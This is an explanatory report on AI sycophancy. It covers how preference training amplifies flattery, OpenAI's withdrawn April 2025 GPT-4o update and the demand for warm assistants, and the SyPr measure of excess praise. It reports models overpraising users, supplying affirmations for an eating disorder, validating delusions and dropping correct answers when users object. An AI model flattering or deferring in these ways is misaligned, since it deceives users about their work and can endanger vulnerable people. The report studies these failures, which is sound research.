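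Crowdworkers then compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections, five people to each pair. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. When they chose the sycophantic reply, they were persuaded by a good argument for something false, not flattered, because the mistake was somebody else's. A person who rates praise of her own essay has an additional reason to rate it highly.

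### When more optimisation meant less sycophancy

If raters and reward models favour sycophancy only sometimes, stronger optimisation doesn't necessarily increase it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. They generated up to 32 answers to each request and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers optimises more strongly for that score.

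As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers deferred less to users' wrong suggestions and repeated users' misattributions of poems less often. Selecting answers by the reward model's scores reduced these forms of sycophancy, though not as much as it could have. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers before the conversation being scored, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers. Since they changed nothing else, this shows that the reward model's usual scoring caused some of the sycophancy.

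For about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model still picked a sycophantic answer when choosing among 4,096 answers from a model told to agree persuasively. A judge that always favoured the truth would have picked a sycophantic answer for only about 25%, the share for which the samples contained no truthful answer.

The results were less favourable for reinforcement learning, which does change the model. During training, Claude 2 gave increasingly biased feedback on users' texts and repeated their mistakes about poets more often. In a training run with another model, biased feedback and deference to wrong answers increased, but the poetry test showed no clear trend. Biased feedback, the behaviour closest to flattery, was the only one that increased in both runs.

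### How a small preference becomes a large one

In preference training, developers usually want the model to give answers that earn high rewards while staying close to its starting point. A model trained only to maximise reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore try to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with.

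This problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives. The trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the user's request and y is a possible answer.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, called the reference model, gives answer y to request x.
- r(x,y) is the reward for that answer.
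- β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, so a small β lets the reward dominate.
- exp is the exponential function, which turns equal steps in reward into equal multiplications of probability.

Dividing each of these products by their sum over all possible answers, usually written Z(x), turns them into probabilities. This solution is optimal because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained model's probabilities and the ones this formula gives. A divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two match, so no other set of probabilities does better.

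Suppose the starting model gives a flattering answer 10% of the time and a plain one 90% of the time, β is 0.1, and the flattering answer earns 0.1 more reward. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.111 to 0.302, which raises the probability from 10% to about 23%. If the flattering answer earns 0.5 more reward, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and the probability rises to about 94%.

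These reward differences correspond to quite mild preferences among raters. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry rule, which gives the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another as 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. The table applies this rule to the example and also shows a model that initially flatters only 1% of the time.

| Reward advantage of flattery | Raters who prefer it | Result from a 10% start | Result from a 1% start |
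|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 47.5% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% | 60% |

If 62% of raters prefer the flattering answer, a model that flattered in the same proportion would do so 62% of the time, but the optimised model in the example flatters 94% of the time. The largest single-feature effect that Sharma and colleagues found, about six points, falls between the last two rows. These percentages are only illustrative, because real systems use different values of β and different reward scales, and training stops before it reaches the ideal solution.

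Under the formula, training makes whichever answer raters prefer more common. In the top row, they lean slightly towards the plain answer, so flattery becomes rarer. The same arithmetic applies whatever the reward measures, such as users' thumbs-up clicks or success in winning customers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief and when it makes it agree less. (They use β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β in their equations means stronger optimisation.) Under weak optimisation, agreement increases if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase agreement even if correcting answers earn more on average. The change is small when the starting model almost never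 or almost always agrees.

They also traced the reward difference back to the raters. Whether the reward favours agreement depends on how strongly raters prefer it in each comparison, as well as how often. If raters narrowly favour agreement in many pairs but reject it overwhelmingly in a few, the reward can still favour correction. These results are mathematical proofs of cause and effect, but they assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation.

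Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing false beliefs and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sorted the prompts by which side the reward favoured and applied best-of-N sampling. Choosing among more candidates increased sycophancy where the reward favoured agreement and decreased it where the reward favoured correction. This could explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, if their tests contained both kinds of prompt in different proportions.

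Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt rates the replies, since she may hold the mistaken belief that a good reply would correct. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings, such as those OpenAI used in 2025, are riskier than the judgments of independent raters.

### What models learn before preference training

In the table, a model that starts with ten times as much flattery usually ends with more of it. Reinforcement learning would have nothing to amplify if the model never flattered. The reference probability comes from earlier training, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

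Between pretraining and preference training, most developers do supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to imitate good replies to many example requests. If those replies are relentlessly upbeat, the model will learn to be upbeat before any rater has compared two answers.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published intermediate versions and most of the training data. They used three tests, covering factual questions, opinions and personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

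The advice test comes closest to measuring praise, because it counts replies that validate the user's feelings or accept a doubtful premise. OLMo 3 scored 52.9% on it after pretraining, 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 87.9% after preference training.

To see which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on answers that agreed with a user's opinion and answers that did not. The difference gave them a "direction" associated with sycophancy. Pushing the activity along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 markedly more sycophantic but hardly affected OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. They tended to describe named people and to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while drier, more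 factual datasets scored lower.

The comparison between stages is good evidence of when sycophancy appeared in these models, but the dataset scores are weaker evidence of why, because the researchers did not retrain a model without the cheerful datasets. Blaming supervised fine-tuning is also complicated, because many of the examples came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training themselves. Some of the raters' influence may therefore have reached the small models through those examples.

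There is little evidence that advertising copy in pretraining data leads chatbots to say "superb" and "amazing", though it is an obvious possible cause. Pretraining text had the lowest average score of any stage in all three of Yang and colleagues' models, but their measure was based on agreement with users' opinions and might well miss a shop's praise of its own goods. A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes advertising copy, then compare how they describe products.

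Pretraining seems to teach deference. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" and measured how far it moved the model's probabilities. Every model that had only been pretrained shifted toward the suggested answer, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from someone described as usually wrong. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a suggested answer began to influence OLMo 2 within the first few billion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining.

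By contrast, pretrained models rarely dropped an answer after a bare "Are you sure?", but every model with further training showed this behaviour. Researchers had long disagreed about whether pretrained models were already sycophantic, and Yao and colleagues think this is partly because studies often measured different behaviours. A model's confidence also affects the result. If later training makes a model surer of its answers, the model may change them less often even though it gives the user's opinion just as much weight.

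### Changing the training to find the cause

Two groups altered the training itself rather than only comparing its stages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied AI judges, which many developers now use in place of some human raters. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to lead a judge towards sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asked a Claude model to write a grading guide for each. Their instructions did not mention agreement, but the guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate [the user's] views".

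They then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with a guide that stressed one of the values and others with a guide that stressed its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time and the second 36.93%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training. This is causal evidence that well-meant instructions to a judge can produce sycophancy, but the effect is small and the researchers had picked values likely to show it. When they used 20 randomly chosen values instead, inappropriate agreement rose for some and fell for others. For comparison, putting a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 existing models, without any further training.

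In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that uses chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

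OLMo's developers labelled nearly half of the preference data without having raters compare the answers. They marked the answers of a large model, Qwen3-32B, as chosen and those of a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model gives better answers but is 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on this part of the data alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. The requests and answers were the same, so the choice of labels caused the difference.

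Only 11 of the about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the assistant didn't abandon a correct answer to please the user in any of them. Training the model only to imitate the chosen answers, and not to avoid the rejected ones, produced less than half of the increase. The model seems to have learned a slight difference between the two Qwen models that was present in all their answers. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy even if no rater ever rewarded it.

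This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' finding that the same stage raised OLMo 3's score on their test of factual objections by only 3.3 points. But the tests differ. Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions and objections of increasing force, some with reasons and citations, and the model was already giving in about 60% of the time before preference training. Blank and colleagues used simpler objections and multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly at first. Preference training may have mainly weakened resistance to mild objections, while the stronger ones often worked even before it. The source of the preference data also matters. The official Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give in after preference training, but its rate of giving in more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained it on pairs of large-model and small-model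 answers.

If the cause is spread so thinly, developers can't easily remove it by deleting bad examples. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy, with little effect. Filtering has worked better where researchers deliberately fine-tuned models on harmful data. In that setting, *Concept Influence* (2026) compared ways of finding the examples that make Qwen and Llama models more sycophantic. Methods based on internal directions, like the one Yang and colleagues used, outperformed influence functions, an older technique that estimates how much each training example affected a model's output. Developers can also add examples instead of deleting them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links biases in reward models to their training data and reduces them with counterfactual examples that target one bias at a time.

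## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the demand for upbeat assistants

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but withdrew the update within days because the model praised users too heavily. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later interviewed dozens of its current and former employees.

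The episode is relevant to the FTC's argument that the need for repeat business restrains sellers of cheap, everyday products, because users in OpenAI's tests were more likely to come back to the version that flattered them.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In the 25 April entry of its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "subtle changes" made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

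Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user objected that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine".

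Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Because the user had requested the praise, ChatGPT was following instructions as well as flattering. But OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also led ChatGPT to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions in ways OpenAI had not intended.

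On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these updates included the late-March version, which OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version because an older one would have lost the March gains in maths, science and coding.

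### A new reward for pleasing users

On 2 May, OpenAI explained the update more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI said it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

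OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary signal scores a plain answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the plain answer wins by 0.15. At 40% the two tie, and at 50% the flattering answer wins by 0.05, an advantage that strong optimisation can amplify. A developer who raises the weight gradually might see little change until the flattering answer starts to win.

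The company called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI concluded more firmly that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated its effect. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

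### Why no test blocked the release

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations, and had experienced staff try the model. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a release but dealt mostly with malicious users. Finally, it ran A/B tests, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

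None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged it. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the model. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, but OpenAI was still developing its own.

The A/B test was also a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it used the same kind of clicks among its measures of the result. If clicks favour flattery, a model trained on them will tend to do well in a test that counts them.

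Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful. In A/B testing, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH "felt off" because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

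The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model slightly off but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. On either account, managers put favourable numbers ahead of the unease of a few specialists, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

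### What return visits measure

OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote in the release notes that people tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected, asking why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying people return to ChatGPT because it is useful.

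That inference is sensible for many uses, because someone who gets bad recipes will eventually look elsewhere. Flattery is harder to detect this way, because a student who believes that her average essay is brilliant may click thumbs-up as sincerely as one who has received good advice. The harm comes later, outside the app, where the feedback buttons can't record it. A teacher marks the essay, and the student may never connect the mark with the chatbot.

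Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. A change that pleased most users but badly hurt this group would still look like a success in an A/B test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, said that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user" in an earlier Times article excerpted by Longreads (2025).

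The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that frequent use can accompany serious harm, but not how often ChatGPT caused it, since some people would have become ill anyway. HH's own contribution is also unclear because it was available for only a few days. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the same pattern, with the heaviest ChatGPT users having the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, but even then, a high return rate is weak evidence that the product is helping them.

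It is still odd that A/B testers liked HH while the public mocked it. One reason may be that the loudest critics were not typical users, so the average rating could have stayed high. Another may be that the release made the pattern visible. In a private chat, a user could take "genius" as a judgment of their particular idea. Once people posted the compliments they had received, anyone could see that ChatGPT gave them out freely, much as the Des Moines dance studio gave out medals.

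### Votes for a cheerful tone

Public leaderboards add to the pressure. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by public votes between pairs of answers. In 2025 LMArena, which runs the site, studied whether tone affected the votes. It had a Gemini model sort chatbots' responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive, while ignoring what the user had written. It then fitted a statistical model that separated the effects of tone, emojis and formatting from the rest of a chatbot's performance.

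Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Under the Elo rating formula used in chess, a 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. When LMArena controlled for tone and style, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

LMArena warned that the analysis was observational. Models that write cheerfully may also write better answers, and some of that difference could remain after the statistical adjustment. Voters also preferred very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena suggests that these negative answers were replies to users who had asked the chatbot to mock them. The tone categories measure enthusiasm rather than flattery, since an answer about volcanoes can be very positive without praising anyone.

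Meta's entry shows how a company can respond to such incentives. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said the experimental version of Maverick had been customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena thought Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its own policies. But it does not object to such optimisation in general, and in a later defence of its work wrote that it is "a positive thing" when testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences.

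### The GPT-5 backlash

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI reported, and PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* repeated in October 2026, that 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic in targeted tests, compared with under 6% of GPT-5's. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

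Many users disliked the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

OpenAI also began to make GPT-5 warmer. Fla reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses* that an August update added phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", and that internal tests found no increase in flattery. If those tests were sound, the update added enthusiasm without adding sycophantic praise.

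Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

GPT-5.1 followed in November with a more conversational tone. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) listed the new personality presets, which included "Friendly", "Professional" and "Candid". OpenAI later added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record further changes to the default tone. The source for the last change in the table is Gangwar's *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (2026).

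| Date | Model | Change to the default tone |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | "More measured and grounded" |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | "More fun to talk to" |

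OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the demand for warmth, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and newer models had a friendly setting.

### Where things stood in late 2026

GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 7 October 2026. The autumn entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mostly cover new features, such as slides, shopping and health data, and give little indication of how warmly the model speaks. The headline of TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the flattery as bad as ever, but that the reporter's own five informal tests gave a different result.

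Broader comparisons also disagree. A Stanford study repeated the original prompts for 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger, as Gubailovsky reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026). *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, a statistically reliable but small increase, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

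Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that newer models did not favour the user's side of a decision more than older models did. They sent 60 standard messages, each from a user leaning one way, to 102 models from 17 companies and measured how far the replies favoured that side. Different prompts may explain why the Stanford result points the other way, and a model can also take a user's side in an argument without praising her work.

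Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the market is not pushing companies towards ever more sycophancy. In their experiment, people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that existing models may already give about as much validation as users want. That would fit what happened in 2025, when users complained both about a model that flattered too much and about one that seemed cold. Even so, the amount of validation users want may not be what serves them best.

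### Should companies meet the demand?

There is a good case for giving people the tone they like. Adults choose their friends and newspapers partly for tone, and a company needs a reason to impose a drier voice on someone who finds warmth encouraging. Some users valued GPT-4o highly. In a post that Fortune quoted, one wrote of the model's affection, "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". People who asked for GPT-4o back had used both GPT-4o and its replacement, and had often used GPT-4o for months, so they had more to go on than someone rating a single reply.

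Their experience is good evidence about what they enjoyed and found helpful in brainstorming, but weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o judged their work accurately. A user who has received too much praise can't correct for it just by using the model longer. She needs an outside check, such as an editor's verdict or a rejected application. Users rated HH highly and returned to it often, so OpenAI had to look beyond the ratings to conclude that it was bad for them.

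Personality settings partly resolve the conflict. A user who has turned up the enthusiasm knows why the assistant sounds enthusiastic, so she is closer to the buyer Judge Learned Hand had in mind, who expected salesmen to exaggerate. But a user who asks for a friendly voice hasn't asked for a kinder verdict on her business plan. Developers could check whether a setting also changes the model's verdicts by having it grade the same drafts in each personality and comparing the marks.

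## Measuring whether praise is deserved: the SyPr framework

OpenAI had no test to measure how much its April 2025 update overpraised people. Such a test is hard to build because the same words can be fair to one user and absurd to another, so counting compliments isn't enough. "Great job!" suits a five-year-old who has just added 5 and 5, but a mathematics professor would find it odd or condescending.

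*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure called SyPr, which defines praise as flattery when it exceeds what the quality of the contribution and the person's expected ability warrant. Few researchers had studied praise directly. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered models that give in to a user's factual error and only 12 covered open praise of a user's abilities or work.

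### How the score works

SyPr first measures observed praise, P. A language model reads a reply sentence by sentence and marks any positive evaluation of the user, their approach to the task, or the result. It rates the strength of each evaluation on a seven-point scale, which the researchers convert to a number between 0 and 1. P is the sum of these numbers. "Yes, that's correct" counts as the weakest praise. "Keep trying" and "That sounds frustrating" don't count because they don't evaluate anything, so SyPr leaves out a good deal of enthusiasm.

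The next step uses two more numbers between 0 and 1. V is the quality of the contribution, and E is the score expected from this person on this kind of task. The difference, Δ = V − E, is the person's relative performance, which is positive when they do better than expected.

Warranted praise, W, depends on Δ:

W = α·σ(β0 + β1·Δ)

- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry rule uses the same S-shaped curve.
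- α is the upper limit on warranted praise, however well the person does.
- β0 sets how much praise a person warrants for merely meeting expectations.
- β1 sets how fast warranted praise grows as performance rises above expectations. (Neither number is related to the β of preference training.)

Excess praise is max(0, P − W), so a reply that contains less praise than W, such as a curt reply to excellent work, scores zero.

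This example uses invented parameters, α = 1, β0 = −1 and β1 = 4. A chatbot gives a child and a professor the same praise, P = 0.8, for the same correct answer, V = 1. If the child's expected score is 0.3, then Δ is 0.7 and W is σ(−1 + 4 × 0.7) = σ(1.8), or about 0.86. W is greater than P, so none of the child's praise is excess. If the professor's expected score is 0.98, then Δ is 0.02 and W is σ(−0.92), or about 0.29, so about 0.51 of the professor's praise is excess.

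Two of the researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 replies as warranted or excessive. The researchers then fitted the formula to part of these labels to get the actual parameters, α ≈ 3.22, β0 ≈ −1.34 and β1 ≈ 4.23. (α can exceed 1 because P adds up several sentences.) The full score is the sum of the excess praise for the person, the process and the result, each calculated separately and given a different weight.

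The labels recorded when praise was too strong but not when it was too weak, so W is better understood as an upper limit on acceptable praise than as the amount the user should receive.

### Results for four models

Vennemeyer and colleagues built 13,200 test cases, each pairing a user with a contribution of known quality. The users ranged from a five-year-old to professors. Some said who they were, and others revealed it over several turns of conversation. The contributions included right and wrong answers to school maths problems and to multiple-choice questions in chemistry and economics. They also included moral arguments of varying quality and sayings that sound deep but mean little, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In half the cases the user added, "What do you think?"

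| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excess praise | Excess without the question | Excess with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Asking for an opinion increased excess praise in every model, although users who ask are the most likely to act on the answer. One of the GPT-5.4 figures appears to be wrong, because the model's last two rates average about 11%, not 15.1%. At 11%, it would rank slightly ahead of Claude.

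The rate of overpraise depended more on the subject than on the model. Claude overpraised in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning, but in 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its replies and DeepSeek in 67.7%.

In one case, a therapist defended the morality of being a physician by saying little more than that being there "seems better than walking away". Claude called this "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". Models mostly praised the user's answer rather than the user. Their praise was most often excessive when it credited an answer with insight, and much less often when it was for completing a task.

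The models also varied their praise too little. In the tenth of cases where the formula allowed the least praise, the allowed amount, W, averaged 0.04 and GPT-5.4's praise averaged 0.43. In the tenth where it allowed the most, W averaged 8.12 (evidently the total for all three kinds of praise), but GPT-5.4's praise averaged only 1.87. Some of that contrast comes from the fitted curve, because the labels barely constrain its upper end.

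Classroom research that doesn't use SyPr's formula has produced similar findings. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared models' feedback with that of human instructors in higher education. For the lowest-scoring students, models included praise in 47% to 57% of their feedback, while instructors did so in 22.6%. Across all students, instructors flagged conceptual errors in 15.0% of their feedback, while models did so in 4.8% to 7.4%.

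### Comparison with human judgments

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested the score on labelled replies that they had not used to fit it. They measured accuracy with AUROC, which is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random reply that people labelled excessive than to a random reply that they labelled acceptable. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | Authors' labels | Educators' labels |
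|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, with a written rubric | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Earlier measure of social validation | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Observed praise (P) alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
| Full SyPr score | 0.919 | 0.843 |

Adding up the praise alone beat both outside methods. Accounting for the quality of the contribution raised accuracy only from 0.851 to 0.863, and most of the remaining gain came from including the user's expected ability. The exact shape of the curve made little difference. A straight line with upper and lower limits scored 0.906.

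The comparison on the researchers' own labels is biased towards SyPr, because they had fitted its parameters to other labels by the same two people. Labels from two American schoolteachers are a fairer test. Each teacher had more than 30 years' experience, and Vennemeyer and colleagues gave them a definition of praise but no training in the framework. SyPr was less accurate on the teachers' labels but kept its lead. Its advantage was smaller when the researchers fitted it to GPT-5.4's replies and tested it on Claude's, where it scored 0.815 and observed praise alone scored 0.785.

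People agreed with one another less than these figures might suggest. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.742 between the two authors and 0.581 between the two educators, but averaged only 0.454 between educators and authors. SyPr can therefore match one group's standard well, but this doesn't show that the standard is right.

### Whose standard of deserved praise?

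Researchers agree in principle that unwarranted praise is sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 kinds of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and "unwarranted praise directed at the user" averaged 1.74, the fourth-highest score. But the experts were told the praise was unwarranted, so they did not have to decide whether it was, which is the hard part. Even with such descriptions, individual experts differed a lot in their ratings. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 is perfect.

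Cultures also differ in how often people praise and in whether they praise effort or results. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept this and present their parameters as one adjustable standard. A school in another country could collect its own labels and refit the formula. This makes the choice of standard visible, but the school would still have to decide which standard to use.

Expected ability is hard to estimate. The researchers had GPT-5.4 guess it from a description of the user and a few sample questions. For a middle-school student doing school maths, the researchers had set E at 0.30, but GPT-5.4 put it at 0.78. Under the fitted formula, the higher estimate lowers the allowed praise of each kind for a correct answer from about 2.7 to 1.3. GPT-5.4's estimates were also inconsistent. Its estimate of a maths professor's score in economics was 72% when the professor simply stated their job,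 but 22% when it had to infer the professor's knowledge from a conversation.

Basing expectations on a person's identity can also build prejudice into the measure. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of automated writing feedback, cites research showing that teachers, especially White teachers, give minority students too much praise and too little substantive criticism. If an assistant expected less of a student because of her background, SyPr would count extra praise for her as warranted. It would be safer to base the expectation on her previous work.

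A deeper problem with judging praise relative to expectations is that, in the fitted formula, V matters only through Δ. A weak writer (E = 0.1) with a middling essay (V = 0.5) therefore warrants the same amount of praise as a good writer (E = 0.6) with a perfect one (V = 1). That may be right for encouragement, but "brilliant" would still mislead the weak writer if she took it to mean that her essay was ready to publish. Under this rule, Audrey Vokes's dance teachers could have justified a lot of praise by expecting very little of her.

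Real teachers don't seem to praise only relative to expectations either. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), a teacher gave high-performing students 209 comments containing praise and low-performing students 91. These are raw counts, so differences in how much feedback each group received could explain part of the gap.

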